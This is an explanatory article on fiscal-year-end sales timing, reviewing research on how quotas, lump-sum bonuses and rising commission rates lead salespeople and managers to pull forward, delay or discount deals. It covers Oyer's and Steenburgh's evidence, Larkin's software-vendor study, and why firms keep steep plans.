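# Fiscal-year-end sales timing: how salespeople game quotas, bonuses and rising commissions

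## How quotas and bonuses reward moving a sale in time

Fiscal-year-end sales timing means shifting a sale from one pay period to another by changing the date the firm records it. Many firms pay salespeople, and some executives, based on the sales they record in a fixed period, such as a month, a quarter or a fiscal year (the twelve months over which a firm reports its results, which need not end in December). If pay jumps or the commission rate rises once sales in the period pass a certain level, a seller can earn more by moving sales between periods, without selling more. The seller can pull a deal forward by getting a customer to sign in March for something the customer would have bought in April, or push it back by holding an order until the next period opens. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) calls this behavior "timing games", which raise the seller's pay without benefiting the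 firm.

Firms can lose a lot of money when salespeople move a sale in time, because a customer may want a discount for signing early. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated that such discounts cost one software vendor 6 to 8 percent of revenue. In a 1998 study, the economist Paul Oyer found that manufacturers' sales rise at the end of the fiscal year and dip at the start of the next, though Steenburgh disputes his interpretation. The incentive behind both findings can be calculated from a pay schedule and a deal that could close in either of two periods.

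### Common pay schedules

A quota is the amount a firm expects a salesperson to sell in a set period. The simplest sales pay is a flat commission, which needs no quota and gives the salesperson the same share of every dollar sold. A lump-sum bonus is a fixed payment for reaching the quota, so pay jumps at that point. An accelerator is a sales level above which each further dollar earns a higher commission rate. Economists also call it a kink, because the line that plots pay against sales bends upward there without jumping. Bonuses and accelerators both make the pay schedule nonlinear, meaning that the next dollar of sales does not always earn the same pay.

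Firms often combine bonuses and commissions. Steenburgh describes the contract at a Fortune 500 maker of office equipment, where salespeople could earn a bonus in each of the first three quarters and a larger one for the full year. They also earned a base commission on every dollar of revenue, with a higher rate on revenue above the full-year quota. About half of their pay came from these incentives.

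*Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021) cites surveys in which about 89 percent of firms used sales quotas and 72 to 80 percent paid bonuses, depending on the survey. It also cites a 1989 count in which 53 percent of sales pay plans had rising commission rates. Steenburgh reports that in the 1998 survey behind the 72 percent figure, 58 percent of firms paid commissions, 35 percent paid both commissions and bonuses, and 5 percent paid salary alone. That survey does not separate flat commissions from rising ones, but only 23 percent of firms paid commissions without bonuses, so at most 23 percent can have paid a flat commission as the only addition to salary. The surveys were published between 1976 and 2000, and today's shares may differ, though Kuhn and Yu also cite a 2017 source for the claim that most plans include accelerators.

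Bonuses can jump sharply at a sales threshold. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, describe a bonus program that a big car manufacturer ran for its US dealers between 2017 and 2019. In the 2017 version, each dealer's monthly goal was its own sales in the same month of the year before. A dealer on the more generous of the two contracts earned nothing extra below 95 percent of the goal, then $100 per car from 95 percent, $200 from 100 percent, $500 from 106 percent and $600 above 120 percent. The manufacturer applied each new rate to every car the dealer had sold that month. A dealer with a goal of 100 cars would earn $21,000 for selling 105 and $53,000 for selling 106, so the 106th car would add $32,000. Huffman and colleagues study which contract the dealers chose, not whether they shifted sales, but a dealer with 105 sales on the last day of the month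 would probably want to persuade a customer who plans to come back next week to buy that day.

### What a moved deal earns the seller

Suppose a customer will buy something worth x next period at full price, and the seller can get the signature this period by offering a discount d. Write w(S) for the pay a seller earns on sales of S in one period, and S1 and S2 for the seller's other sales this period and next. Pulling the deal forward changes the seller's pay over the two periods by

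gain = w(S1 + (1 − d)x) + w(S2) − w(S1) − w(S2 + x)

The first two terms are the seller's pay if the deal closes early at the reduced price, and the last two are the pay if it closes on its natural date. The gain from closing early is what the deal adds to pay this period minus what it would have added next period.

Under a flat commission at rate r, S1 and S2 cancel and the gain is −rdx. Without a discount, the gain is zero, and the seller has no reason to care which side of the deadline the deal falls on, apart from getting the commission a little sooner. A discount makes the gain negative because it reduces the seller's commission along with the firm's revenue.

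An accelerator can reward a seller for discounting a deal to close it sooner. Suppose a seller with two $500,000 deals earns 2 percent on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10 percent on everything above it. That schedule is mild for software. Managerial Econ's *REPOST* (2013), a blog post on Larkin's research, describes a typical one as climbing from 2 percent at $100,000 of sales to 25 percent at $8 million. If the deals close in separate quarters, each earns the seller $10,000, for a total of $20,000. If the seller instead takes 20 percent off the second deal and closes both in the first quarter, the first still earns $10,000, but the second earns 10 percent of $400,000, or $40,000. The total is $50,000, which is $30,000 more. The firm gives up $100,000 of revenue and pays the extra $30,000 in commission for a sale it was going to make anyway. Under a flat 4 percent commission,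 the same move would cost the seller $4,000.

The seller could gain even from a discount much larger than 20 percent. The second deal earns a commission of 10 percent of its discounted price this quarter or 2 percent of its full price next quarter, so the seller earns more by closing it now at any discount below 80 percent. In practice, discounts are presumably lower because the firm has approval rules and many customers need less persuading.

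*Paying People to Lie*, by the economist Michael Jensen (2003), shows the same effect for a manager whose bonus rises ever more steeply with results. In its example, the manager earns $12,000 a year for meeting the budget two years running. Reaching 80 percent of budget one year and 120 percent the next earns $10,000 and then $20,000, an average of $15,000 a year for the same total output. Any bonus schedule that gets steeper as results rise rewards this unevenness, and the manager can gain even if the swings lower total performance. Chrysler introduced a plan of this type for its dealers in January 2001, and Jensen blames it for an 18 percent fall in the company's sales that April, though a single bad month could have other causes.

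### Who pulls forward and who pushes back

With a lump-sum bonus, a seller's incentive to move a sale depends on how close they are to the quota as the period ends. Consider a seller who has sold $950,000 against a $1 million quota, with a $20,000 bonus for reaching it and a 2 percent commission on all sales. A $100,000 deal is due next quarter, but the customer will sign now for 10 percent off. The discounted sale brings the seller's total for the quarter to $1,040,000 and earns the bonus. Commission on the deal falls from $2,000 to $1,800, so the seller gains $19,800 overall. The firm loses $10,000 in revenue and also pays the seller the extra $19,800.

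This assumes that the deal would not have decided whether the seller earned next quarter's bonus. If it would have, the seller has traded one bonus for another and lost $200, but may still prefer a certain bonus now to one that depends on a quarter that has not started.

If the same seller is already at $1,050,000, the incentive reverses. Another $100,000 in sales earns $2,000 in commission in either quarter, but next quarter it also counts toward a new quota. Steenburgh credits Oyer and Jensen with predicting both that sellers who would otherwise fall short pull orders in and that sellers who have already made quota push orders out. Jensen extends the second prediction to people who have no hope of reaching the target. A seller at $600,000 with a week left loses no bonus by saving orders for the next quarter. The same goes for managers close to a cap on their bonus, since results beyond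 the cap earn them nothing this year. But a seller who has passed an accelerator has reason to pull in still more orders, because each further dollar now earns the high rate.

Jensen watched one management team go through both phases. The top managers of a durable-goods manufacturer, short of their bonus targets, announced in September that prices would rise 10 percent on January 2, which gave customers a reason to order before year-end. By November they could see that they would still miss the targets, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen considers the loss consistent with managers moving bad news into a year when they would miss their targets anyway. In another case, managers at a heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the revenue in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling them, at great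 expense, in a warehouse near the customer.

Some of Jensen's examples involve much more than timing. At the Korean unit of the speech-software company Lernout & Hauspie, 30 deals signed in the last nine days of one quarter made up 90 percent of that quarter's recorded revenue, and the unit later had to cancel 21 of them. Jensen picked these anecdotes to make a case, and he concedes that the evidence on what such gaming costs is not extensive.

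Oyer (1995), in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, sets out a model in which all salespeople can vary their effort over the fiscal year but only some can influence when their customers buy. A rush of sales before a deadline may therefore come from salespeople working harder, changing the timing of orders, or both.

### Paying for the wrong thing

The shape of the pay schedule leads salespeople to game the timing of sales. It also encourages discounting, as does the common practice of paying on revenue when the firm wants profit. The economist George Baker modeled this kind of problem in 1992. As Lazear and Oyer (2007) summarize the model in *Personnel Economics*, the firm wants to maximize V, which it cannot write into a contract, so it pays on P, a measure that tracks V imperfectly. The employee has private information about how each possible action affects P and V.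 Tying pay more closely to P increases effort, but some of that effort goes into actions that raise P a great deal and V hardly at all.

P in this model is a proxy, the measured quantity that the firm rewards in place of what it wants. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Baker's model gives one reason for this, which is that employees have little reason to look for actions that move P alone until their pay depends on it.

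A flat commission rate removes the incentive to move a sale in time, but the seller still has an incentive to discount to win a sale, even without a deadline. Suppose a machine costs $400,000 to build and lists at $500,000. The seller thinks the customer has a 50 percent chance of buying at the list price and a 70 percent chance at 20 percent off. On a flat 4 percent commission, the seller can expect to earn $10,000 by holding the price and $11,200 by cutting it. The discount reduces the firm's expected margin before commission from $50,000 to zero.

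Paying commission on profit would discourage salespeople from offering discounts to close deals. It would not stop them from shifting the timing of sales if the firm kept a lump-sum bonus, because a seller just short of a profit quota has the same reason to close a profitable deal before the period ends as one just short of a revenue quota.

### The case for straight-line pay

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) makes the best-known theoretical argument for linear pay. In its model, a worker acts continuously through the pay period to raise or lower results, which are also subject to small random shocks. The worker dislikes risk to the same degree at any level of wealth (economists call this constant absolute risk aversion). If the employer can observe only totals such as revenue, costs or profit, the best contract for the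 employer is a fixed amount plus a constant share of those totals. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this result partly to the worker's many options. Someone who can watch the running total and adjust every day can exploit any bend in the pay schedule, for instance by coasting once a bonus is safe, whereas a constant rate makes an hour's work worth the same throughout the quarter.

The proof holds only under those assumptions, and the worker in the model chooses effort, not the date on an order form. But the logic carries over easily enough, and Jensen uses it to advise firms to keep budgets for planning and remove every kink and jump from pay. The only motive for shifting profit between years would then be the interest on it. He grants that a dishonest manager could still inflate the numbers, because pay still rises with them under a straight-line pay plan.

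Many firms still keep their thresholds. Managers at the Chinese menswear company that Kuhn and Yu studied said that targets made head office's expectations clear to each shop, and that higher rates further up helped keep the best salespeople. Results from its 103 shops give some support to the idea that thresholds motivate people. Staff there could hardly move sales between months, so Kuhn and Yu were most likely measuring effort. Average sales on the last day of a month were higher when a threshold was within reach. Monthly pay included a small bonus at the target and higher commission rates at 130 and 160 percent of it, and sales bunched even at those two upper levels, which carried no lump sum. Standard theory predicts a gap there, since anyone who gets that far has reason to keep going. Kuhn and Yu attribute the bunching to teams adopting the thresholds as shared goals. If they are right,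 a firm that replaces its thresholds with a single commission rate may lose some effort along with the timing games. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much of the firm's period-end surge is extra work and how much is sales taken from the next period.

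## Sales at the end of the fiscal year: Oyer's evidence and Steenburgh's challenge

If pay schedules lead salespeople and executives to crowd sales into the end of a pay period, firms' reported revenue should rise then. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for this pattern in data on manufacturers in many industries. Ten years later, Steenburgh examined individual salespeople's monthly sales and contracts, and concluded that bonuses mostly produce extra work. Both found a rush of sales before the deadline, but they disagree about where those sales come from.

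### Separating the fiscal year from the season

Many products sell better at some times of year than at others, so a rise in revenue at the end of a fiscal year may have nothing to do with pay. Researchers can tell the effect of bonuses from that of the season only because many firms close their books in months other than December. More than 30 percent of US firms did so in the sample used in *The Choice of Fiscal Year and the Earnings–Return Relationship*, a 2019 journal article. Only 44 percent of furniture makers had fiscal years ending in December, compared with 83 percent of paper companies.

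Suppose two firms make office machines, and one ends its fiscal year in December and the other in June. Customers buy 10 percent more than usual from October to December, and the end of a fiscal year adds another 5 percent to a firm's usual sales. From October to December, the first firm sells 15 percent more than usual and the second sells 10 percent more. From April to June, the first firm's sales are normal and the second firm's are up 5 percent. In both quarters, the firm ending its fiscal year is 5 percentage points ahead. Seasonal demand cannot explain the gap because it affects both firms equally.

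Such comparisons let Oyer separate the year-end rise, and the dip that follows it, from the usual seasonal swings. Steenburgh quotes Oyer's estimates for three industries. Computer makers' sales rose 5.3 percent at the end of the fiscal year and fell 6.4 percent at the start of the next. Sales of office machines rose 4.3 percent and then fell 4.4 percent, and sales of optical supplies rose 6.2 percent and then fell 4.1 percent.

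This method is weaker because firms choose when their fiscal years end. Binz and Kapons (2025), in *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect*, note that retailers tend to close in December or January, after the Christmas season. A manufacturer that closed its books at the end of its busy season would report a strong last quarter and a weak first quarter even if it paid no bonuses. Comparing firms within an industry removes the seasonal patterns they share, but not those peculiar to one firm. Researchers could address this by following firms that change their fiscal year and checking whether the rise in sales moves with it. Binz and Kapons cite a count of 1,786 US firms that made such a change between 1993 and 2008, and they used such firms to check their main result, which concerns profits.

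Their data also show that the sales pattern extends beyond manufacturing and the 1990s. They studied US public companies from 1989 to 2023, excluding financial firms and utilities, and found that sales rise more or less steadily from the first fiscal quarter to the fourth. Last-quarter sales exceeded first-quarter sales by 1.1 percent of a firm's total assets. Since average quarterly sales are 24.5 percent of assets, the gap is about 4.5 percent of a typical quarter's revenue, or roughly half the gap between the last and first quarters in Oyer's three industries. Binz and Kapons do not test why sales rise, and they warn that none of their results show cause and effect, because firms choose their own fiscal quarters.

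### What firm totals can and cannot show

In a 1995 working paper, Oyer found that average prices in many industries are substantially lower toward the end of the fiscal year, as expected if salespeople offer discounts to meet a deadline. But price changes could not account for all of the year-end rise in revenue, so salespeople must also have been working harder or persuading customers to order early without a discount.

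The size of the effect also varied across industries with the type of product, the method of distribution and the average turnover of salespeople. These differences make sense if salespeople cause the pattern. A customer can take delivery of a copier a month early more easily than fresh food, and a salesperson who expects to leave soon has little reason to protect next year's sales. The link with turnover is also some evidence that salespeople are involved and not just executives, whose bonuses have no obvious connection with how often salespeople quit. But the evidence is indirect, because turnover may differ between industries for the same reasons that products and customers do.

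Oyer did not see the pay contracts and reasonably assumed that incentives are tied to the end of the fiscal year. Oyer also could not separate salespeople's decisions from those of executives, who can change prices or hurry shipments.

It is even harder to tell moved sales from extra effort, because both can produce a rise and a dip of about the same size, as in Oyer's estimates. Steenburgh notes that one might infer from the similar sizes that timing games play a large part, since an order pulled forward adds to one quarter exactly what it takes from the next. But salespeople who work hard in the last three months of the year and work less in the next three could produce the same figures without moving any orders.

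Firm totals can also hide salespeople's timing games. Suppose five salespeople each pull a $100,000 order from January into December to make quota, while five colleagues who have already met their quotas each delay a $100,000 order from December to January. Together they have moved $1 million of orders, but the firm's December total is unchanged.

### Looking for the January dip

Steenburgh's data came from the office-equipment maker with quarterly and full-year bonuses. They cover 2,570 salespeople in six sales forces from January 1999 to December 2001, with an average of 19.5 months of records per person. The products ranged from desktop machines costing less than $1,000 to room-sized equipment costing several hundred thousand dollars. December was by far the most important deadline because the full-year bonus was worth almost as much as the three quarterly bonuses combined, and promotions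 and raises also depended partly on the full-year quota.

The test relies on sales after the deadline. A $50,000 order raises December's sales by $50,000 whether the salesperson pulled it forward from January or won it through extra work, but only pulling it forward lowers January's sales by the same amount. Holding orders back until January lowers December's sales and raises January's. Steenburgh therefore treats a January dip as a measure of how much of the December spike came from sales pulled forward.

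Steenburgh accounted for seasonal buying by using the sales of about 800 independent resellers that sold the firm's products to small and rural customers. The resellers earned a flat commission in the first two years, with a monthly bonus added in the third, so they had no special reason to concentrate their sales at the end of a quarter.

Steenburgh first analyzed average sales in each sales force, looking only for year-end effects. December sales were about 20 percent above normal, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and January sales were about 29 percent below, so the bonus seems only to pull sales forward. When Steenburgh also allowed for the quarterly bonuses, the December spike grew to about 77 percent and the January dip was about 31 percent, so the dip equaled 41 percent of the spike. Sales also rose by about 28 percent in the last month of the other quarters, with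 no dip in the month that followed.

Steenburgh attributes the change to the baseline. Sales in March, June and September are high because of the quarterly bonuses, and if the model counts those months as normal, December looks less exceptional than it is. This probably explains only part of the change, because a lower baseline should also have made the January dip smaller, and the dip grew slightly instead. The model's weight on the resellers' sales roughly doubled at the same time, so some of the change may come from the seasonal adjustment.

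The criticism also applies only in part to Oyer, who compared whole fiscal quarters. At a firm with the contract Steenburgh studied, each of the first three quarters has a bonus deadline, so mid-year sales include some that bonuses produced. This would make the year-end rise look smaller than the full effect of the bonuses. But because the first quarter also has a deadline, quarterly bonuses would not obviously exaggerate that quarter's dip in sales.

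### What the individual records add

Steenburgh's main analysis compares each salesperson's sales with their own sales in a normal month, and groups salespeople by how close they were to quota just before the deadline. That distance determines whether a salesperson gains by booking orders early or by delaying them.

On average, salespeople brought in $62,000 more than normal in December and $6,300 less in January. By this measure, about 10 percent of the December spike was sales pulled forward. Steenburgh concludes that the bonuses led people to work harder, not to shift the timing of sales. The 90 percent interval for the January change runs from a fall of $12,300 to a rise of $300, so it only just includes zero, and a fall of $12,300 would mean that about 20 percent of the spike was pulled forward.

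The account managers, who sold the firm's basic products and made up 1,512 of the 2,570 salespeople, also show a clearer result than the averages do. Their sales in a normal month were about $63,500. The table shows how far their sales differed from normal around the full-year deadline. The last column gives the January change divided by its standard deviation, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate. Chance alone seldom produces a result more than two standard deviations from zero.

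| Share of full-year quota reached before December | December change | January change | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota already met | +$75,200 | −$16,000 | 3.5 |
| 11/12 to all | +$56,700 | −$16,100 | 2.1 |
| 8/12 to 11/12 | +$55,300 | −$9,100 | 2.0 |
| 4/12 to 8/12 | +$29,100 | +$1,100 | 0.3 |
| Up to 4/12 | +$5,500 | −$400 | 0.1 |
| Zero or less | −$30,500 | −$9,600 | 1.0 |

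January sales fell most clearly among account managers who had met the quota or had a realistic chance of meeting it. For them, the January dip equaled 16 to 28 percent of the December spike. They were the ones with a reason to pull orders forward, either to reach the full-year bonus or to earn the higher commission rate above quota.

Steenburgh estimated 36 January changes, one for each of six groups in each of six sales forces, so one or two might reach two standard deviations by luck. A dip of 3.5 is unlikely to be luck, especially when the two neighboring groups show dips as well. The dip doesn't show up in the firm-wide estimate partly because the model treats the six sales forces as six draws from a common population, which gives the 1,512 account managers about the same weight as a specialist force of 90.

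The January dip is an imperfect measure of timing games, even for the account managers. It may overstate them because people who worked unusually hard in December may rest in January. It may also understate them because a salesperson having a good year would normally sell more than usual in January too, which could hide the drop caused by moving orders up to December. Strong sales may have hidden a similar drop after the quarterly deadlines. Across the firm, people who had already met their quarterly quota sold $38,700 more than normal in the last month of the quarter and about $11,600 more in the month after, though the second figure is uncertain. If only the quarterly bonus had mattered, they would have had reason to ease off, so the best explanation may be that they were doing well, although their sales also counted toward the full-year quota.

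A test confined to January would also miss orders pulled forward from February or March. Because Steenburgh measured revenue and not the discount on each deal, a December sale won by cutting the price counts as extra effort if revenue doesn't dip afterward. Larkin's study of a software vendor used records of individual deals, so it could examine those discounts directly.

Steenburgh has good evidence that most of the December spike at this firm was not sales pulled forward from January. The claim that salespeople there did not manipulate the timing of sales is harder to defend, given what the account managers did.

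### When customers control the date

Steenburgh found little shifting, which is surprising because the firm's salespeople seemed to be in a good position to shift sales. They worked closely with their customers, many of whom were replacing old machines that still worked. Steenburgh considers two explanations.

The first is supervision. Managers met each salesperson at least once a month to review every prospective customer. Many managers had once sold to the same accounts, so they could call a customer if they suspected that a salesperson was holding back an order. But they had no reason to stop salespeople from pulling orders forward.

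Steenburgh prefers the second explanation, that customers decide when to buy. The resellers' sales also rose in the last month of each quarter, rose further in December and fell in January, though the resellers' pay gave them no reason to aim for those dates. Customers may wait until the end of a quarter to see whether they have money left in their budgets. If so, a salesperson who tries to close on another date may lose the sale.

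Other research supports the idea that buyers follow their own calendars. Binz and Kapons cite studies that found firms made more of their capital purchases near the end of the year, partly to reduce their taxes and partly because managers feared losing unspent budget. This need not undermine Oyer's comparison, since a December rush among customers would lift the sales of all their suppliers, whenever the suppliers' fiscal years ended. But it would distort the comparison if suppliers matched their fiscal years to their customers' budgets. A firm that sells mainly to the US government, for example, might end its fiscal year in September, when the government does.

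Budget deadlines can also make it easier to pull a sale forward. A customer with unspent money in December may be willing to buy a machine it would otherwise have bought in February, but a customer that has spent its budget cannot buy early, whatever the discount. Steenburgh had no data on customers' fiscal years and so could not compare these two kinds of customer. The resellers' small and rural customers may also have budgeted differently from the corporations and government agencies that the firm's own salespeople served.

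### Shops where sales could hardly be moved

One way to isolate effort is to study workers who have almost no control over when customers buy. Kuhn and Yu studied staff close to this position, in Chinese menswear shops. Most customers were walk-in shoppers in a hurry, and few had long-term relationships with the staff. The staff could not change prices, and the shops recorded each sale electronically at once. Customers also had reason not to buy more than they needed, because shops in China do not usually give refunds.

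Kuhn and Yu looked at shops that were within three days' typical sales of a threshold on the last day of the month, and compared their sales that day with sales on similar days when no threshold was within reach. A shop sold about $582 of clothing on an average day. When the monthly target was within reach, shops sold $240 more on the last day, an increase of 41 percent. The small bonus at the target may explain part of that, but sales also rose by $191, or 33 percent, when the first accelerator above the target was within reach. The estimate for the second accelerator was $258, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

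A shop that has been selling well all week is more likely to be near a threshold and to have a good last day, so Kuhn and Yu adjusted for sales on the three days before. They also found that shops that had finished within reach of a threshold sold no less at the start of the next month. The extra sales therefore seem to have come from staff serving customers better or faster, and a large rise before a deadline does not by itself show that salespeople shifted the timing of sales.

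The effect may be a different size at the firms that Oyer and Steenburgh studied. The shops sold about 11 items a day, so a few extra sales could raise the day's total by a third. A person who sells expensive machines closes far fewer deals and may have more to gain by changing the date of one.

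## Discounts and deal timing at a software company: Larkin's study

Enterprise software, the large systems that companies use to run their operations, is sold through contracts so big that one can determine whether a salesperson has a good quarter. Buyer and seller negotiate the price, so a discount given to meet a deadline shows up in the deal's records. Larkin used such records from a leading vendor to study how much salespeople cut prices to close deals on dates that suited them.

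Larkin's data cover nearly 8,000 deals closed by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000 and the average discount was more than 30 percent, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans*, a blog post on Larkin's article by Kwak, a veteran of two enterprise software companies.

### Negotiated prices and rising commissions

*Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, a second paper by Larkin on the same vendor, describes how its salespeople worked. Most sales took 12 to 24 months to complete. A salesperson could take 20 percent off any deal without asking a manager. Commission was a share of the price after the discount, and the rate rose with the salesperson's total sales in the quarter. The table shows a representative schedule, which Larkin disguised to protect the company's identity.

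| Sales in the quarter | Commission rate |
|---|---|
| First $250,000 | 2% |
| Next $250,000 | 4% |
| Next $500,000 | 8% |
| Next $1 million | 12% |
| Next $2 million | 15% |
| Next $2 million | 20% |
| Above $6 million | 24% |

The sales total that determines a seller's commission rate resets to zero every quarter. A $250,000 deal earns the seller a $5,000 commission if it is their only sale of the quarter, and $60,000 if they have already sold more than $6 million.

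Salespeople cannot change the timing of every deal. Some customers have budgets that let them buy only in a particular quarter, while others would sign at any point in the next three to six months. A salesperson with a large deal that must close in a particular quarter earns most by getting the flexible customers to sign in that quarter too.

### Comparing each deal with the quarters on either side

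For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. Suppose a salesperson closed a $300,000 deal in the second quarter, and had other sales of $200,000 in the first quarter, $1.5 million in the second and nothing in the third. On the schedule above, the deal added $36,000 to the second quarter's commission. At the same price, it would have added $11,000 in the first quarter or $7,000 in the third. The salesperson therefore earned at least $25,000 more by closing the deal in the second quarter than in either of the others.

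Larkin then estimated how much extra discount salespeople gave to close deals in the quarter that paid them best. They agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. If customers alone decided when to buy, the price should not depend on how much the salesperson gained from the timing.

Kwak notes that discounts were highest at the beginning and end of the quarter, when closings also clustered. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a blog post based on an early draft, describes a large cluster on the last day of the quarter and a much smaller one on the first. It says that salespeople used discounts both to speed up purchases and to delay them. The high discounts at the start of the quarter fit this account, since a customer who is ready to sign in March may want something in return for waiting until April.

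Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of revenue. That is $21,000 to $28,000 on an average deal, or very roughly $170 million to $220 million over the seven years. According to the blog post, the loss was about as large as the vendor's total spending on sales commissions. Figures in Larkin's second paper make this plausible. In its sample of 4,412 deals worth more than $50,000 each, the average price was $660,000 and the average commission was $34,600, or about 5 percent.

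Even so, most of the discounting had other causes. If the $350,000 average is the price after a 30 percent discount, the list price was $500,000 and the discount was $150,000. Timing games would account for less than a fifth of that discount.

### Could the discounts have been deliberate?

Larkin reports that robustness checks rule out another explanation, price discrimination, in which the vendor discounts at the end of the quarter on purpose. A customer who needs the software in February will pay more than one who can wait until the end of March, so a vendor that cuts prices only in the last days of the quarter can charge the first customer more and still sell to the second. If this explained Larkin's results, the discounts would be profitable for the vendor rather than a cost.

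The two explanations predict different patterns of discounts. If the vendor is setting discounts to suit its customers, similar customers should get similar discounts on March 30, whoever is selling. If salespeople are gaming the commission plan, the discount should depend on how much the salesperson has already sold that quarter. Someone with $1.5 million in sales has much more reason to cut the price than someone with $100,000. A fair test has to compare salespeople within the same quarter, because a company-wide promotion would increase discounts and also put more salespeople on high commission rates.

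Larkin's second paper adds evidence that salespeople had some control over the dates of their deals. Each year, the vendor admitted the top 10 percent of its salespeople by annual sales to a "Sales Club". Members got a gold star on their business cards, a company-wide email from the chief executive and a short trip to somewhere like Hawaii, but no cash. At the end of the third quarter, the vendor told everyone the sales total needed at that point to be in the top 10 percent.

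Some salespeople near that cutoff had a large deal due early in the next fiscal year. They could hold a smaller deal until then to earn more commission, or close it before the year ended to improve their chances of getting into the club. One ten-year veteran had a $1.2 million deal due in the first quarter of fiscal 2000 and a $200,000 deal that could close then or a quarter earlier. The smaller deal would have earned a 12 percent commission if it closed in the same quarter as the large one, and 2 percent if it closed on its own. The veteran closed it on the last day of fiscal 1999, giving up about $20,000 in commission.

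Among salespeople who were not close to the award cutoff, each extra $10,000 in commission they could earn by waiting made them at least 30 percentage points less likely to close the smaller deal early. For those within 20 percent of the cutoff, the figure was about 13 points. Customers' budget calendars cannot easily explain the difference, since customers have no reason to care how close a salesperson is to an award. The comparison depends on Larkin's assumption that the date of each salesperson's largest deal was fixed and the dates of smaller deals could move. It also doesn't cover discounts.

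Larkin estimated that salespeople valued a place in the club at about $27,000. The same calculation around ranks that carried no prize gave values of about $1,100 or less, none distinguishable from zero. An annual award can therefore produce a rush at the end of the fiscal year even when commissions restart every quarter.

Salespeople at this vendor seem to have had more influence over when deals closed than those at Steenburgh's office-equipment maker. This may be because a negotiation that lasts more than a year gives a salesperson more choice over the closing date.

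### Managers with quotas of their own

The average discount was above 30 percent, but salespeople could offer only up to 20 percent on their own, so managers must have approved many of the price cuts. Au and Kawai (2015), in *Optimality of Quota Contract*, point out that a salesperson without full authority over prices can persuade managers that a discount is necessary. Managers may need little persuading. One reader who replied to Kwak's post and reported 25 years in the industry blamed quarter-end discounts mainly on executives who press salespeople to close every possible deal.

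The reader also argued that most salespeople are below quota at any given time and so have no accelerator to pursue. This objection is weaker against Larkin's explanation because the commission rate in the schedule above starts rising after the first $250,000 of the quarter. Pressure from executives could explain why discounts generally increase at the end of a quarter, but it less easily explains why they are larger when the individual salesperson has more to gain.

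Sales managers usually have quotas too, and meet them through their subordinates' sales. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied pay and sales records from 2008 to 2011 for 7,492 managers and 61,092 of their subordinates at 244 firms. Both salespeople and managers passed their quotas by less than 5 percent nearly four times as often as they missed them by less than 5 percent.

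Extra work, early orders or a late cut to the quota could each produce that ratio. Benson therefore looked at two decisions that managers make about weak performers, the first of which is whether to replace them. A new hire who sells to businesses typically needs six to twelve months to reach full productivity, so replacing someone in the autumn lowers the team's sales this year but may raise them later. A manager just short of quota has a reason to wait until the new year, which protects this year's sales at the possible expense of later ones without changing the date of any order.

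Managers can also lower the quota of a salesperson who has fallen behind. This gives the salesperson a reason to keep selling by making a bonus attainable again, but the whole team may come to expect such cuts. Benson compared weak performers whose sales would determine whether their manager met quota with weak performers whose managers would meet or miss it regardless. Managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13 to 15 percent of the quota adjustments and of the decisions to keep weak performers.

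Benson did not examine discounts, so the records cannot show whether managers near a quota approve more of them. But a manager who would keep a weak salesperson to meet a quota would probably also be lenient about discounts that helped meet it.

### Why firms keep such plans

The 6 to 8 percent is the cost of mispricing, not the net effect of the commission plan. Suppose a vendor takes in $100 million a year and loses another $7 million to discounts that salespeople give to time their deals. If a flat commission ended those discounts but salespeople sold 3 percent less, revenue would rise to about $104 million. If they sold 10 percent less, it would fall to about $96 million. Larkin's estimate doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it measures prices under the existing plan and not how hard the same people would work under another. It also appears to leave out the extra commission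 the vendor pays when salespeople crowd their deals into one quarter.

The case for steep plans depends largely on that extra effort, which Steenburgh found among office-equipment salespeople and Kuhn and Yu found in menswear shops. Freeman, Huang and Li (2019), in *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, come closer to measuring the net effect by studying an insurer that made its sales incentives steeper. The change led to some gaming, but it raised output by more than the gaming cost. The firm kept about two-thirds of the net gain, and fewer workers left. Insurance agents usually have less freedom to cut prices than software salespeople, so the net effect at a software vendor could be worse.

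Software managers give a different reason for steep commission plans, according to the blog post on Larkin's draft: they need them to keep their "superstar" salespeople. On the schedule above, someone who sells $8 million in a quarter earns about $1.36 million in commission, an average rate of 17 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for someone who sells $1 million. A firm that switched to a single rate would have to overpay its average salespeople or risk losing its best ones to a competitor. But a firm could pay its best salespeople generously without resetting their sales totals every quarter, and the reset is what makes the date of a deal so valuable.

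The blog post proposes a flat commission, with the 7 percent saved shared between the firm and its salespeople. Kwak doubts that a firm could persuade experienced salespeople to accept such a plan, because they would assume that management was trying to cut their pay. The resulting suspicion and departures might cost the firm more than the discounts do.

Steep plans may also appeal to people who overestimate how much they will sell. On the schedule above, someone who expects to sell $4 million in a quarter expects $475,000 in commission, but will earn only $55,000 if they sell $1 million. They have overestimated their sales fourfold and their pay almost ninefold, whereas at a flat rate they would have overestimated both fourfold. The firm may therefore attract such people while paying them less than they expect.

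Larkin and Leider (2012), in *Incentive Schemes, Sorting, and Behavioral Biases of Employees*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Participants solved multiplication problems and chose between a fixed payment for each correct answer and a payment that rose as they got more right. The experimenters set each person's rising rate so that matching their practice-round performance would earn them slightly more under the fixed rate. In the working-paper version, Larkin and Leider (2011) reported that highly overconfident participants were 45 percentage points more likely to choose the rising rate by mistake. The mistake cost them 15 percent of their earnings in those rounds, and they kept making it even when told exactly how much they had lost.

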